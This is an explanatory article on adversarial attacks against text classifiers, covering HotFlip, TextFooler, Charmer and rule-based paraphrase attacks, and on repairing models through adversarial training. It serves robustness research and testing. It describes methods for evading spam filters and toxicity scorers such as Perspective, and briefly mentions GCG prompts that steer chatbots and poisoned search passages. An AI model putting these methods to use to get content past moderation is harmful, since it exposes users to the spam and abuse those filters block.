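# Using adversarial text perturbations to find and repair weaknesses in NLP models

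## How a small edit to a text can change a classifier's answer

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories. Spam filters sort email into wanted and unwanted, sentiment classifiers sort reviews into favourable and unfavourable, and moderation systems flag threats or abuse. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. They often make few mistakes on ordinary test data, but small edits to a text can still cause errors. An adversarial example is an input that someone has edited so that the model errs although the correct answer has not changed. Spammers can use such examples to get past filters, and developers can use them to find where a model has learned something wrong and where a repair might help.

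*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a sentiment classifier built on BERT, a widely used language model from Google. The classifier rated the sentence "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. When "Perfect" was replaced with "Spotless", it rated the sentence negative with 100% confidence, although both versions plainly praise the actor.

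### From words to a score

A neural network works on numbers, so software first splits the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. Each token then becomes a one-hot vector, a list as long as the model's vocabulary with a 1 in that token's place and zeros everywhere else. In a vocabulary of 5,000 words, "perfect" is a 1 and 4,999 zeros. This list contains no information about how "perfect" relates to "spotless" or any other word, so the model multiplies it by a table of learned numbers. Because only one entry in the list isn't zero, the multiplication picks out a single column of the table. That column is the token's embedding, the vector the model uses to represent it. *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis* (Maas, Daly and colleagues, 2011) gave each of 5,000 words an embedding of 50 numbers, trained so that words of similar sentiment ended up close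 together.

The network computes a score for each class from the embeddings and turns the scores into probabilities. Real networks do this through many layers, but a toy model with invented numbers shows the principle. In this model, each embedding has two numbers, and a word adds twice the first number minus the second to the "positive" score. Suppose "perfect" has the embedding (1.2, 0.4), which adds 2.0, and the other four words add 0.2 between them, for a total of 2.2. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns a score z into a probability. For 2.2 it gives 0.90, so the model's answer is "positive".

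The loss measures how wrong that answer is. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class, here −ln 0.90, or about 0.11. Training adjusts the model's weights (all its learned numbers, including the embeddings) to lower the average loss over the training examples.

The gradient is how fast the loss changes as each input number changes. For the embedding of "perfect" it is about (−0.20, 0.10), so the loss rises if the first number goes down or the second goes up. Training uses a gradient to change the weights so that the loss falls, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input so that the loss rises. In the toy model, the attacker therefore wants a word with a lower first number and a higher second one. If "spotless" is at (−0.3, 0.9), swapping it in lowers the total score to −1.3 and the probability of "positive" to 0.21,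 and raises the loss to 1.54. The sentence still means the same thing, but the model has a bad embedding for "spotless", as could easily happen with a word that seldom appears in film reviews. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses the gradient in this way to search systematically for character edits.

Labelled examples for sentiment classification often come from the IMDB review dataset, which Maas and colleagues (2011) gathered from the Internet Movie Database. Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset* page lists 25,000 "highly polar" reviews for training and 25,000 for testing. According to the documentation on Hugging Face, negative reviews gave the film at most 4 points out of 10, positive ones gave at least 7, and no film appears in both sets. The task is fairly easy because lukewarm reviews are left out. Their best model classified 88.89% of the test reviews correctly. *Scaling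 Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) reports accuracy of at least 86.1% for a model with 7.6 million parameters and at least 96.5% for one with 14 billion.

### Why text is not like an image

Much of the theory of adversarial examples comes from work on image classifiers, which are easier to attack. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, and it got 98.63% of the test images right. They then changed each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, by up to 0.15 in the direction that raised the loss. A single step cut accuracy to 60.20%, and twenty smaller steps cut it to 32.47%. The network classified one altered image of a 7 as a 1 with 71% confidence.

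The problem is usually stated as finding the input x′ that is closest to the original x but gets a different label. The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) points out that this is straightforward for images, because the distance between two images can be calculated and the gradient can guide the search. Measuring distance and searching are both harder for text. It is unclear how far "perfect" is from "spotless", and there is no series of words in between that would let one change into the other in small steps. Using embeddings does not solve this, because an embedding generally matches no word after a gradient step, as Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*.

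An edit to a text is also always visible, and even a tiny one can change the right answer. Ebrahimi and colleagues use the example "this was a good movie". Replacing "good" with "bad" should change the model's answer, so it isn't a failure when it does. An attack on text is only interesting if its edits are label-preserving, meaning that a human reader would still give the same answer.

Attackers mostly settle for one of two substitutes for an invisible edit, which TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* calls visual and semantic similarity. Visually similar text looks almost the same as the original, typically with a few characters altered, like a typo, and a spellchecker may undo much of the change. Semantically similar text is a paraphrase, and the attack usually relies on a second language model, which can also be wrong, to check whether the meaning is preserved. Howe and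 colleagues assumed that their attacks left the correct label unchanged, then checked a random sample by hand for the tasks where the design did not guarantee it.

### The parts of an attack, and what the attacker can see

Morris and colleagues based TextAttack, an open-source toolkit, on the observation that attacks on text share a common structure. They describe every attack by four choices, and sixteen published attacks fit this scheme. The table shows two of them: TextFooler, which produced the "spotless" example, and DeepWordBug, which makes typos.

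| Part | What it settles | TextFooler | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | What counts as success | Any wrong class | Any wrong class, or one the attacker picks |
| Constraints | Which edited texts are valid | Similar word, same part of speech, similar sentence meaning | Small total number of character edits |
| Allowed edits (the toolkit's "transformation") | Where candidates come from | Swap a word for a near-synonym | Insert, delete, replace or swap characters |
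| Search method | Which candidates to try, and in what order | Most influential words first | Most influential words first |

With only two classes, making the classifier choose any wrong class is the same goal as making it choose a particular wrong class. Both attacks in the table use a greedy search, which settles one word at a time and never goes back. Beam search keeps the best few partial solutions at each step, so it is more likely to keep a combination of edits that looks unpromising at first.

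The result is very different without a search. Hummel and colleagues also trained a spam filter on DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, to 98.75% accuracy. They applied a fixed series of edits to a handful of spam messages: spellings like "netw0rk cust0mer", stray spaces, and "Thanks for your time." at the end. The edits didn't change any message's classification from spam to legitimate. This doesn't show that the filter is robust, because nobody searched for edits that would have worked.

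How well an attacker can search depends on their access to the model. A white-box attacker can read the model's gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs and has to learn by trial and error. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) also describes a middle case, in which the attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, attacks that, and hopes the result carries over. It recommends the white-box setting for worst-case testing, and a developer who tests a model in-house already has that access. Seeing only the outputs still helps an attacker a lot. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek padded spam with words typical of legitimate email. An attacker who guessed the words without feedback needed up to 150 of them to get half of the blocked spam through, but 30 were enough for an attacker who could send test messages to the filter.

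### Find, repair, test again

Biggio and Roli distinguish reactive defence, in which designers wait for a real attack and then fix the weakness, from proactive defence, in which they simulate attacks before release, fix the weaknesses they find and repeat the process. For text classifiers, the proactive cycle starts with a search for failures, ideally for failure regions, which are sets of related inputs on which the model errs for the same reason. The repair may be further training on correctly labelled failures, or a patch, a small addition or change that corrects the behaviour without retraining all the weights. Retesting must include a fresh search against the repaired model, because a model can learn the old adversarial examples and still fail on similar texts.

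Biggio and Roli trace the field to work on spam filtering, particularly *Adversarial Classification* by Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004). The filter in that paper missed 94 of 481 spam emails before any attack and all 481 once the spammer could add up to 20 words to each. A filter that took the spammer's strategy into account missed 93, but its assumptions about the spammer's methods and costs were exactly right. When the two sides kept taking turns, they never reached a stable state. Words that helped the spammer in one round stopped helping after the filter adapted, the spammer dropped them, and soon they worked again.

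Adversarial training, the commonest repair, builds the search into the training itself. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it in one formula. They wrote it for images, with a small shift added to the pixels. For text, a set of allowed edits takes the place of the shift:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{x' \in \mathcal{S}(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\right]$$

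The inner maximum in the formula is the attack. For a text x with correct label y, it finds the text x′ with the highest loss L among all those the allowed edits S(x) can produce, including the original. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses the weights θ that make the average of this worst loss over the data D as small as possible. In the toy model, suppose the allowed first words are "perfect", "flawless" and "spotless", with losses of 0.11, 0.12 and 1.54. Ordinary training counts this sentence's loss as 0.11, which leaves little to reduce. Adversarial training counts it as 1.54 and adjusts the weights until "spotless" no longer produces a high loss.

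If the worst loss were small enough for every text, no allowed edit could fool the model. The catch is the maximum. A sentence of twenty words with ten synonyms for each has more than 10^20 variants, so training has to make do with whatever a search turns up, and a stronger search may later find something worse. For images, Mądry and colleagues had some reason to trust their search: from 100,000 random starting points around an image, it kept ending at similar losses. A search over word swaps comes with no such reassurance. (Some methods add noise to the embeddings instead of editing words, which makes the search smooth again but no longer produces real text.)

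### Counting successes

In an example from TextAttack's documentation, the developers ran the DeepWordBug attack on 200 film reviews against an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text word by word. Before the attack, the model classified 157 reviews correctly, so its clean accuracy, the accuracy on unedited test data, was 157/200, or 78.5%. The attack made the model misclassify 128 of those 157, an attack success rate of 81.5%. This rate excludes the 43 reviews the model got wrong from the start because, as Howe and colleagues explain, those mistakes could come from a lack of ability rather than a lack of robustness. The model still classified the remaining 29 reviews correctly, so its accuracy under attack was 29/200, or 14.5%.

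A success rate means little without the attack budget, which is the number of edits, search steps or model calls the attack may use. In this run, DeepWordBug's successful attacks used 32.7 model calls on average and changed 15.5% of the words, or about three words in a typical review. An attack with ten times as many calls might also have fooled the model on some of the 29 reviews where DeepWordBug failed.

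Robustness transfer is protection against an attack not used in training. Morris and colleagues measured it on an LSTM with 3,000 training sentences. The figures are percentages of test sentences the model got right, and an epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Training | No attack | DeepWordBug | TextFooler | HotFlip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.30 | 23.46 | 2.23 | 64.57 |
| Against DeepWordBug, 75 epochs | 73.16 | 44.74 | 13.42 | 66.87 |
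| Against TextFooler, 20 epochs | 61.85 | 40.09 | 29.63 | 55.75 |

Training on typos helped a little against synonym substitution. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 2.23% to 13.42%, though the attack still succeeded about 82% of the time. Training against TextFooler lowered HotFlip's success rate from about 16% to 10%, which looks like transfer. But the model's accuracy under HotFlip fell from 64.57% to 55.75%, because its accuracy on unperturbed text had dropped by 15 points.

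## HotFlip: choosing character edits from the gradient

HotFlip is a white-box attack on classifiers that process text one character at a time. Ebrahimi and colleagues presented it in 2018 and used it to find a news classifier's errors and to retrain the classifier. One of their examples is a news item about the South African township of Soweto marking its 100th birthday "in a mood of optimism". The classifier labeled it World with 57% confidence. When they changed "mood" to "mooP", the classifier labeled it Science/Technology with 95% confidence.

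Finding such an edit by trial and error is slow. In a text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70, each character can become any of 69 others, so an attacker who tries every flip has to run the classifier 13,800 times. HotFlip instead estimates the effect of every flip from a single gradient.

### Scoring a flip

A character-level network receives each character as a one-hot vector, with one entry for every character in the alphabet. Changing a "d" to a "p" alters two of those entries: the one for "d" drops from 1 to 0, and the one for "p" rises from 0 to 1. The gradient contains a number for each entry, the rate at which the loss would change if that entry grew. Raising the "p" entry by 1 should therefore add roughly the gradient value for "p" to the loss, and lowering the "d" entry by 1 should subtract roughly the value for "d". For a flip from character a to character b at position i,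 with J as the loss, this gives

$$J(x_{\,i:\,a\to b}) - J(x) \;\approx\; \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

The attacker needs one forward pass, which runs the text through the network to get the loss, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. These two passes give the values for every character at every position, so the attacker then only has to subtract and pick the largest result.

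This example uses invented gradient values for the word "mood" and a five-letter alphabet. The bold number in each row is the gradient value for the letter currently in that position.

| Position | a | d | m | o | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (m) | 0.1 | 0.3 | **0.2** | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| 2 (o) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | **0.8** | 1.0 |
| 3 (o) | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | **0.3** | 0.5 |
| 4 (d) | −0.2 | **−0.5** | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

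The attack changes the final "d" to "p", producing "moop", because this flip should raise the loss the most, by 0.7 − (−0.5) = 1.2. The largest value in the table is 1.0, for "p" in position 2, but the "o" already there has a value of 0.8, so that flip should raise the loss by only 0.2.

### Insertions and deletions

Inserting a character pushes the rest of the word one place to the right, so Ebrahimi and colleagues treat an insertion as a series of flips. In their example, "past" becomes "pas!t" when the fourth position changes from "t" to "!" and the fifth from blank padding to "t". A deletion shifts the rest of the word to the left. When "actor" becomes "actr", the fourth position changes from "o" to "r" and the fifth from "r" to blank. The estimated effect of the whole edit is the sum of the estimates for its flips.

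An insertion near the start of a long word changes many positions, so its total can be large just because it sums many such terms. To compare edits fairly, the method divides each total by the length of the edit's vector. An edit made of N flips has N entries of −1 and N entries of +1, so its vector has length √(2N). If an insertion takes four flips and totals 2.0, its normalised score is 2.0/√8, or 0.71. The single flip in "moop" scores 1.2/√2, or 0.85, and now ranks higher.

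This correction may not matter much in practice. In a follow-up paper, *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) tried two ways of normalising the scores and found that neither had much impact.

### Several edits at once

One flip often isn't enough to change the model's prediction, and the best pair of flips may not include the best single flip. Suppose flip A scores 1.2 and flip B scores 1.0, but the best next flip adds 0.3 after A and 0.9 after B. A greedy search picks A and reaches a total of 1.5. A beam search of width two keeps both A and B, recomputes the gradient for each edited text, and finds the sequence starting with B, which has a total score of 1.9.

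A gradient-guided beam search of width b that makes up to r flips needs O(br) forward passes and as many backward passes. Measuring the exact loss of every candidate would instead take O(brL|V|) queries, where L is the length of the text and |V| is the size of the alphabet. For b = 10, r = 5, L = 200 and |V| = 70, the gradient method needs about 50 forward and 50 backward passes, while the exact search needs about 700,000 queries. Even if a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward one, the exact search takes more than 4,000 times as long.

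The original HotFlip ranked the sequences in the beam by the sum of their gradient estimates, so errors could build up. The translation follow-up replaced the estimates for flips already made with the true loss, which the forward pass already computes, and used an estimate only for the next flip. Ebrahimi and colleagues report that this worked better.

The beam width needed depends on the text. In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) ran HotFlip against a toxic-comment classifier and counted the flips needed to change its answer. The average was 13.8 with a beam of width 1, 4.6 with width 5 and 4.5 with width 10. Most of that difference came from the roughly 15% of comments made up largely of repeated profanities. For the other 85%, the averages were 2.24, 2.18 and 2.16, so a greedy search (width 1) did almost as well as the wider beams.

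### Where the estimate goes wrong

The gradient describes how the loss responds to a very small change in the input. A flip is a larger change that replaces one character with another, and the estimate assumes that the loss keeps changing at its initial rate all the way from the first character to the second.

The sentiment example with "perfect" and "spotless" shows the size of the error. The gradient at "perfect" was (−0.20, 0.10), and replacing the word moved the embedding by (−1.5, 0.5). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives an estimated rise in loss of 0.35. The actual rise was about 1.4, four times the estimate, because the loss curve is nearly flat when the model is confident in the right answer and gets steeper as its confidence falls.

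In the toy model, the wrong numbers don't affect the ranking, because a word that lowers the score more always has both a higher estimate and a higher loss. Real networks don't have this property. Many contain units called ReLUs, which output zero for any negative input and pass positive inputs through unchanged. If a unit's input is negative, a tiny change leaves its output at zero, so the gradient through it is zero. A flip may still push the input well above zero, and the estimate will miss that effect entirely. In *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019) attribute the poor results of attacks that rely on the gradient alone to this abrupt change in slope at zero and to the large distances between embeddings, which can separate even synonyms.

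Several groups have measured how well the gradient ranks edits. In the translation follow-up, Ebrahimi and colleagues applied the best estimated flip to every word of each German test sentence and compared the estimated rise in loss with the true one. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 would mean identical order. Both quantities are sums over the words in a sentence, so they tend to grow with its length, and 0.61 may overstate how well the gradient ranks flips within one sentence. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) examined whole-token replacements in an attack on a search system. The gradient ranked the replacement that was actually best first only 9% of the time, but placed it in the top ten 58% of the time. Picking from tens of thousands of tokens is harder than picking from 70 characters, so a character attack may do better.

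These figures suggest using the gradient to draw up a shortlist and then running the model on each candidate. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, tested how much the shortlist helps on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They attacked 30% of the tokens in each text and measured how badly the model then predicted the text, as an average loss per token. Unedited text had a loss of 3.92. Using only the gradient's first choice at each position raised it to 8.91, and using the best of 100 checked candidates raised it to 11.65. Random tokens gave 8.52, so the gradient's first choice was barely better than chance. (Replacing tokens also makes a text less predictable in itself, so none of these figures is a count of the model's mistakes.)

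The same thing happens with classifiers. Lei and colleagues let each attack replace up to 20% of the words in Yelp reviews. An attack that chose its replacements from the gradient alone succeeded on 9.1% of the reviews. Their attack used the gradient to choose up to five words at a time, then ran the classifier on combinations of possible replacements. It succeeded on 55.9% and took less than twice as long. The gain is smaller for character flips. Gil and colleagues point out that the gradient estimate "is not guaranteed to be correct". They added forward passes to HotFlip and cut the average number of flips from 4.5 to 3.2, but each attack took nearly three times as long.

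Another remedy is to search only where the straight-line estimate is most accurate. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a method for finding tokens that make language models malfunction, limits each search step to tokens whose embeddings are close to that of the current token. This restriction excludes distant replacements, some of which may be the most damaging.

### The attack on a news classifier

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on AG News, a collection of short news items in four classes of equal size: World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. It has 120,000 items for training and 7,600 for testing. Their classifier, a CharCNN-LSTM, builds a vector for each word by running 1,000 filters, each six characters wide, over its characters. Two LSTM layers then process the sequence of word vectors, and a final layer picks the class. The classifier got 8.27% of the unedited test items wrong, a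 lower error rate than that of a recent model that had set records on several benchmarks.

The attack used a beam search of width 10 and could change at most 10% of an item's characters. To protect the meaning, it could not turn a word into another word in the vocabulary. An edit could produce "moop" but not "moon", which a reader would take for a different word instead of a typo.

On a tenth of the test set, beam search fooled the classifier on more than 90% of items, even when success required the classifier to give the wrong class at least 90% confidence. Greedy search was less effective, particularly when the required confidence was high. When it was 50%, the attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average, or about eight in a 200-character item. Around 80% of the edits were flips, and deletions outnumbered insertions by two to one.

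Part of the reason is that a character-level model computes a separate vector for each string, whereas a word-level model gives every unfamiliar string the same "unknown" token. The vector for an edited word can land near that of an unrelated word, and the later layers then receive it as input. After "local" was changed to "loral", the nearest words were "moral", "Moral", "coral" and "morals". After "past" was changed to "pas!t", the nearest words included "pasturing" and "pasture".

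The edits fooled people much less often than they fooled the classifier. Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled 600 items that the classifier had originally got right, with at least three workers per item. Half of the items carried edits that had fooled the classifier. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean items and 85.71% on the edited ones. They disagreed with the official label on about one clean item in eight, which suggests that some news items fit more than one class. The edits added less than two percentage points of error, so on the whole they preserved the labels.

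The researchers also ran a black-box attack that made random character changes and watched the output. It did much less damage than HotFlip. Using the gradient helps most when the attacker has a precise aim or can make only a few edits. When Ebrahimi and colleagues edited every word in a sentence, random edits ruined a translation nearly as thoroughly as edits chosen from the gradient. But to remove one particular word from an English translation of a French sentence, the gradient-guided attack needed 1.9 character changes on average, while the random attack needed 7.7.

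HotFlip needs the model's gradients, but the edits it finds can also work on a model whose gradients are secret. Gil and colleagues trained a small network to imitate HotFlip's choices against their own toxicity classifier. They then used the network to edit 136 toxic comments and submitted the edited comments to Perspective, Google's toxicity-scoring service. With an average of five flips per comment, 42% moved from "toxic" to "uncertain" or "non-toxic". In a separate check, human annotators judged 89.8% of toxic sentences toxic before such an attack and 87.6% after it.

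### Retraining on the flips

HotFlip is fast enough that Ebrahimi and colleagues could use it during training. At each step they created adversarial versions of the current training texts and added them, correctly labelled, to the originals. They used only flips, because insertions and deletions take longer to generate, and tested the repaired model only against flips. To save more time, they skipped the beam search, computed the gradient once per text and applied the highest-scoring flips all at once. They changed 20% of the characters, a share they chose by tuning.

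They compared this with two other kinds of adversarial training. One added noise to the character embeddings in a direction that raised the loss, adapting a method that Miyato and colleagues developed for words. The other used random character edits. They retested each trained model by running a new beam search against it over the whole test set, with no minimum confidence.

| Training | Error on clean text | Attack success rate |
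|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| With embedding noise | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| With random edits | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| With HotFlip edits | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on random edits hardly helped and made the model slightly worse on clean text. Random flips seldom hit the model's weak points, so it could already handle most of the extra training examples. Embedding noise did target weak points, but HotFlip training lowered the attack success rate by almost three times as much. Of the three methods, only HotFlip trained on real texts selected using the gradient.

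The error on clean text also fell, from 8.27% to 7.65%, or about 47 fewer errors on the 7,600 test items. This is unusual for a repair of this kind. The paper gives a single figure for each method, without the variation between training runs, so some of this gain could be luck, though the drop in attack success is far too large to explain that way.

Still, the attack worked on more than two thirds of the items. On the usual definition of the success rate, the ordinary model got about 2% of all items right under attack and the repaired one about 28%. Ebrahimi and colleagues call the remaining error unacceptable and attribute it mainly to the difference between the two searches. The training attack chose all of its flips from one gradient, computed on the unedited text, so several of them might fall in the same important word. Once the first flip has made that word unrecognisable, the others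 add little. The beam search used to test the model recomputes the gradient after each flip and makes the next one where it will do the most harm, so the model was tested on more damaging combinations of flips than it had been trained on.

Training against the beam search would have tested this explanation directly, but it would have been much slower, and the paper reports no such run. The translation follow-up offers indirect evidence. Ebrahimi and colleagues used the same quick attack in training and in the retest, making one edit in every word based on a single gradient. They measured quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation. For French to English, the ordinary system scored 37.54 on clean text and 5.36 under attack. After adversarial training, it scored 37.15 on clean text and 31.94 under attack. Training took about three times as long as usual.

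This looks like an almost complete repair, probably in large part because the system was trained and tested on the same kind of attack. The system had to train on each type of damage before it could cope with it. Under a severe form of random noise, the repaired system scored only 7.78, against 4.75 for the ordinary one and 36.10 for a system trained on that noise. Training on both kinds of example gave 30.01 under the gradient attack, 34.42 under the random noise, and 37.81 on clean text.

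The 69.32% also calls for caution because the retest was guided by the repaired model's own gradients, and a model can have misleading gradients without being robust. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) describes how to create this situation on purpose. In the original sentiment model, HotFlip needed to replace only one token to change the answer on 31.7% of the texts. In the manipulated model, the gradient pointed to the first token whether or not it mattered, and a similar share of texts, 31.4%, took two replacements. Adversarial training might have made the news classifier's gradients less informative as a side effect, even though nobody manipulated them. A search that ignores gradients would have helped to rule this out, but Ebrahimi and colleagues report none for the retrained model.

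### Stronger searches, spellcheckers and proofs

BERT and most other modern models split text into tokens that often span several characters, so they have no gradient for an individual character and HotFlip's character version doesn't apply. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu et al., 2024) introduced Charmer, an attack that needs only the model's outputs. Charmer puts a space at each position in turn to find the 20 positions where this raises the loss most, then tries every character at those positions. It keeps the best edit and repeats. Against a BERT classifier for AG News, it succeeded 98.51% of the time with an average of 3.68 edits, so the weakness to typos isn't limited to the character-level networks of 2018.

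The same researchers used Charmer for adversarial training on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, allowing one edit per sentence in both training and testing. Charmer's success rate fell from 64.02% to 20.34%, but accuracy on clean text also fell, from 92.43% to 87.20%. The training did not protect against synonym swaps, which succeeded about 95% of the time before and after. Training on the same attack used in testing again produced a large gain, but a single edit is a modest threat. With up to ten edits, Charmer fooled the normally trained model every time.

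Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested two defences that alter text before it reaches BERT. One corrects typos, and the other maps similar-looking words to a shared code. Earlier evaluations of both had assumed an attacker who never changes the first or last letter of a word, leaves short words alone, edits no word twice and uses only lowercase letters. Under those rules, the Charmer attack succeeded 70.34% of the time against the typo corrector and 0.96% of the time against the shared codes. Without the rules, it succeeded every time against both. Dropping only the lowercase rule raised its success rate against the shared codes to 98.09%.

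For small models, researchers can prove that no edit works, rather than only search for one that does. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) trained a simple convolutional classifier on AG News and ran it on every text that one insertion, deletion or replacement could produce, up to 85,686 variants of a single item. It classified 62.07% of the items correctly in all variants. Charmer's search had given a figure of 62.20%, so it found nearly all the items that one edit could make this model misclassify.

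Allowing two edits produced too many variants to check, so the researchers calculated an upper limit on how far any one edit can shift the classifier's scores. If the correct class leads by more than twice that limit, no two edits can overturn it. This method takes about a hundredth of a second per item, but it is conservative, guaranteeing only 38.80% of items against one edit and 13.93% against two. The classifier also has to be built so that the limit stays low, and its accuracy on clean text was 74.80%, compared with about 92% for the classifiers in the HotFlip experiments.

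### Swapping whole words

The flip formula works for any one-hot input, so a word-level attack only requires replacing the alphabet with a vocabulary. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) describes later uses of gradient-guided token swaps, such as creating planted passages that rank highly in search results. Another is GCG, which finds prompts that steer a chatbot's output. Researchers have also used edits of this kind to train BERT classifiers and reward models, which score a chatbot's answers.

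Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a convolutional sentiment classifier for sentences from film reviews. To keep the swaps label-preserving, they allowed one only under three conditions:

1. The embeddings of the two words must have a cosine similarity above 0.8. This measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum.
2. Both words must be the same part of speech.
3. The old word must not be a stop word, such as "the" or "of", and the new one must not be another form of the same word.

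In one of the resulting examples, a scathing sentence describes "enigma" as "a good name" for such an obtuse film. Changing "good" to "terrific" made the classifier mislabel the sentence, although the praise is still only for the title. The conditions don't always preserve the meaning. In another example, "exudes" was changed to "infuses" in a sentence about an actor who exudes none of the charm a film needs, which made the sentence unidiomatic and its meaning unclear.

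With one or two swaps per sentence, the attack produced only 41 adversarial examples, or 2% of the sentences that the classifier had got right. Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that such examples pose less of a threat to word-level models. But the low yield may be due more to the strict conditions than to the robustness of the classifier. Lei and colleagues achieved their 55.9% success rate on Yelp reviews against a word-level convolutional network too, but with looser conditions and up to a fifth of the words open to change. They also showed five people a small sample of texts from their full attack, which rephrases whole sentences as well. The readers' majority verdict on Yelp reviews and emails was as accurate as on the originals. On news articles, which they had to label as real or fake, its accuracy fell from 70% to 50%.

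## Search-and-replace rules that expose bugs

One drawback of using HotFlip's character edits for debugging is that hardly anyone would type them. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) make this objection in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, using a question about publicised cases of teacher misconduct. A reading-comprehension model correctly answered "What has been the result of this publicity?" with "increased scrutiny on teacher misconduct". Changing "has" to "haL" cut the answer to "teacher misconduct", which is wrong, but the edit also makes the question nonsensical. Changing "What has" to "What's", which people write all the time, produced the same wrong answer.

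Ribeiro and colleagues call the second kind of edit a semantically equivalent adversary, which is a paraphrase that keeps the meaning but changes the model's answer. Their black-box method searches for such paraphrases and turns them into general rules, such as "replace *color* with *colour*", which a developer can read and judge.

### Scoring a paraphrase

The search first translates a sentence into Portuguese and French and then back into English. The translation systems give each possible result a probability, and the method combines those from the two languages. "Good movie!" may come back as "Good movie", "Good film", "Great movie" or, very rarely, "Movie good". Ribeiro and colleagues preferred translation to comparing embeddings because a translation system also gives unnatural sentences a low probability.

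The raw probabilities aren't comparable from one sentence to another. If a sentence has many good paraphrases, they have to share the probability, and each gets only a little. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example in their conference slides. "Good movie" becomes "Great movie" with probability 0.1, while the single word "good" becomes "great" with probability 0.2, although the substitution is the same. The remedy is to divide by the probability of getting the original sentence back:

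$$S(x,x') = \min\left(1,\; \frac{P(x'\mid x)}{P(x\mid x)}\right)$$

"Good movie" comes back unchanged with probability 0.35 and "good" with probability 0.7, so "great" now scores 0.29 in both cases.

A paraphrase counts as equivalent if its score reaches a threshold. Ribeiro and colleagues set this threshold by asking crowd workers to judge a set of paraphrases and choosing the value that best separated the equivalent ones from the rest. That value was 0.0008, so a paraphrase passes if it is at least 1/1,250 as probable as the original. This is less lenient than it sounds, because a sentence's probability is a product of many word probabilities and drops quickly when a few of the words are unusual.

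The program then runs the model on the paraphrases and keeps those that change its answer. One model correctly answered "pink" when asked "What color is the tray?" about a photograph. It answered "green" to "What colour is the tray?", "Which color is the tray?" and "What color is it?". It also answered "green" to "How color is tray?", but that sentence is ungrammatical and no use for debugging.

### From one failure to a rule

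Few developers would read thousands of single failures, and the important patterns are hard to spot in such a list. The method therefore generalises each failure into several candidate rules. It takes the shortest run of words that changed, then makes longer versions that include the neighbouring words. It also makes versions that replace some of the words with part-of-speech tags, such as WP for question pronouns ("what", "who") and VBZ for third-person singular present-tense verbs ("is", "has").

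In the question about publicity, "What has" became "What's". Replacing "has" with its part-of-speech tag gives the rule "What VBZ → What's", which also turns "What is" into "What's". A broader version, "WP VBZ → WP's", also covers "Who is".

Broad rules can change a text's meaning or make it ungrammatical, so the next step is to apply every candidate rule to a collection of texts and keep only those for which at least 90% of the results count as equivalent to the originals. "What → Which" fails because it produces questions like "Which is he doing?", but the narrower "What NOUN → Which NOUN" passes. The contraction rule also passes, although its VBZ tag matches "does" and so produces questions like "What's the bird eat?", which are acceptable only in casual speech.

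Many of the surviving rules overlap. The last automatic step picks a set R of at most B rules, where B is the number a person is willing to read:

$$\max_{|R|\le B}\; \sum_{x} \max_{r\in R}\; S(x, r(x))\cdot \mathrm{SEA}(x, r(x))$$

The sum runs over the texts x that the model originally got right. SEA is 1 if rule r turns x into an equivalent text that the model gets wrong, and 0 otherwise. Because of the inner maximum, each text counts only once, however many rules cause an error on it.

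Suppose that "What NOUN → Which NOUN" causes errors on questions 1 to 4, "What color → Which color" on questions 1 to 3, and "color → colour" on questions 1 and 5, all with a score of 1. If B is two, picking the rules with the most errors would give the first two, which cover four questions. A greedy search also starts with the first rule, but then picks the rule that adds the most to it. That is the third rule, since it adds question 5 and the second adds nothing.

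Finding the best set is computationally intractable in general, but the greedy search always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best total. Suppose B = 10. At any step, adding all ten rules of the best set would close the whole gap to the best total, so at least one of them must close at least a tenth of the gap by itself. The greedy search picks a rule that does at least as well, so after ten picks at most 0.9^10, or 35%, of the original gap is left. For larger sets this figure rises towards 1/e, or 37%. The guarantee applies only to the choice among candidate rules, not to finding bugs that the paraphrases never triggered.

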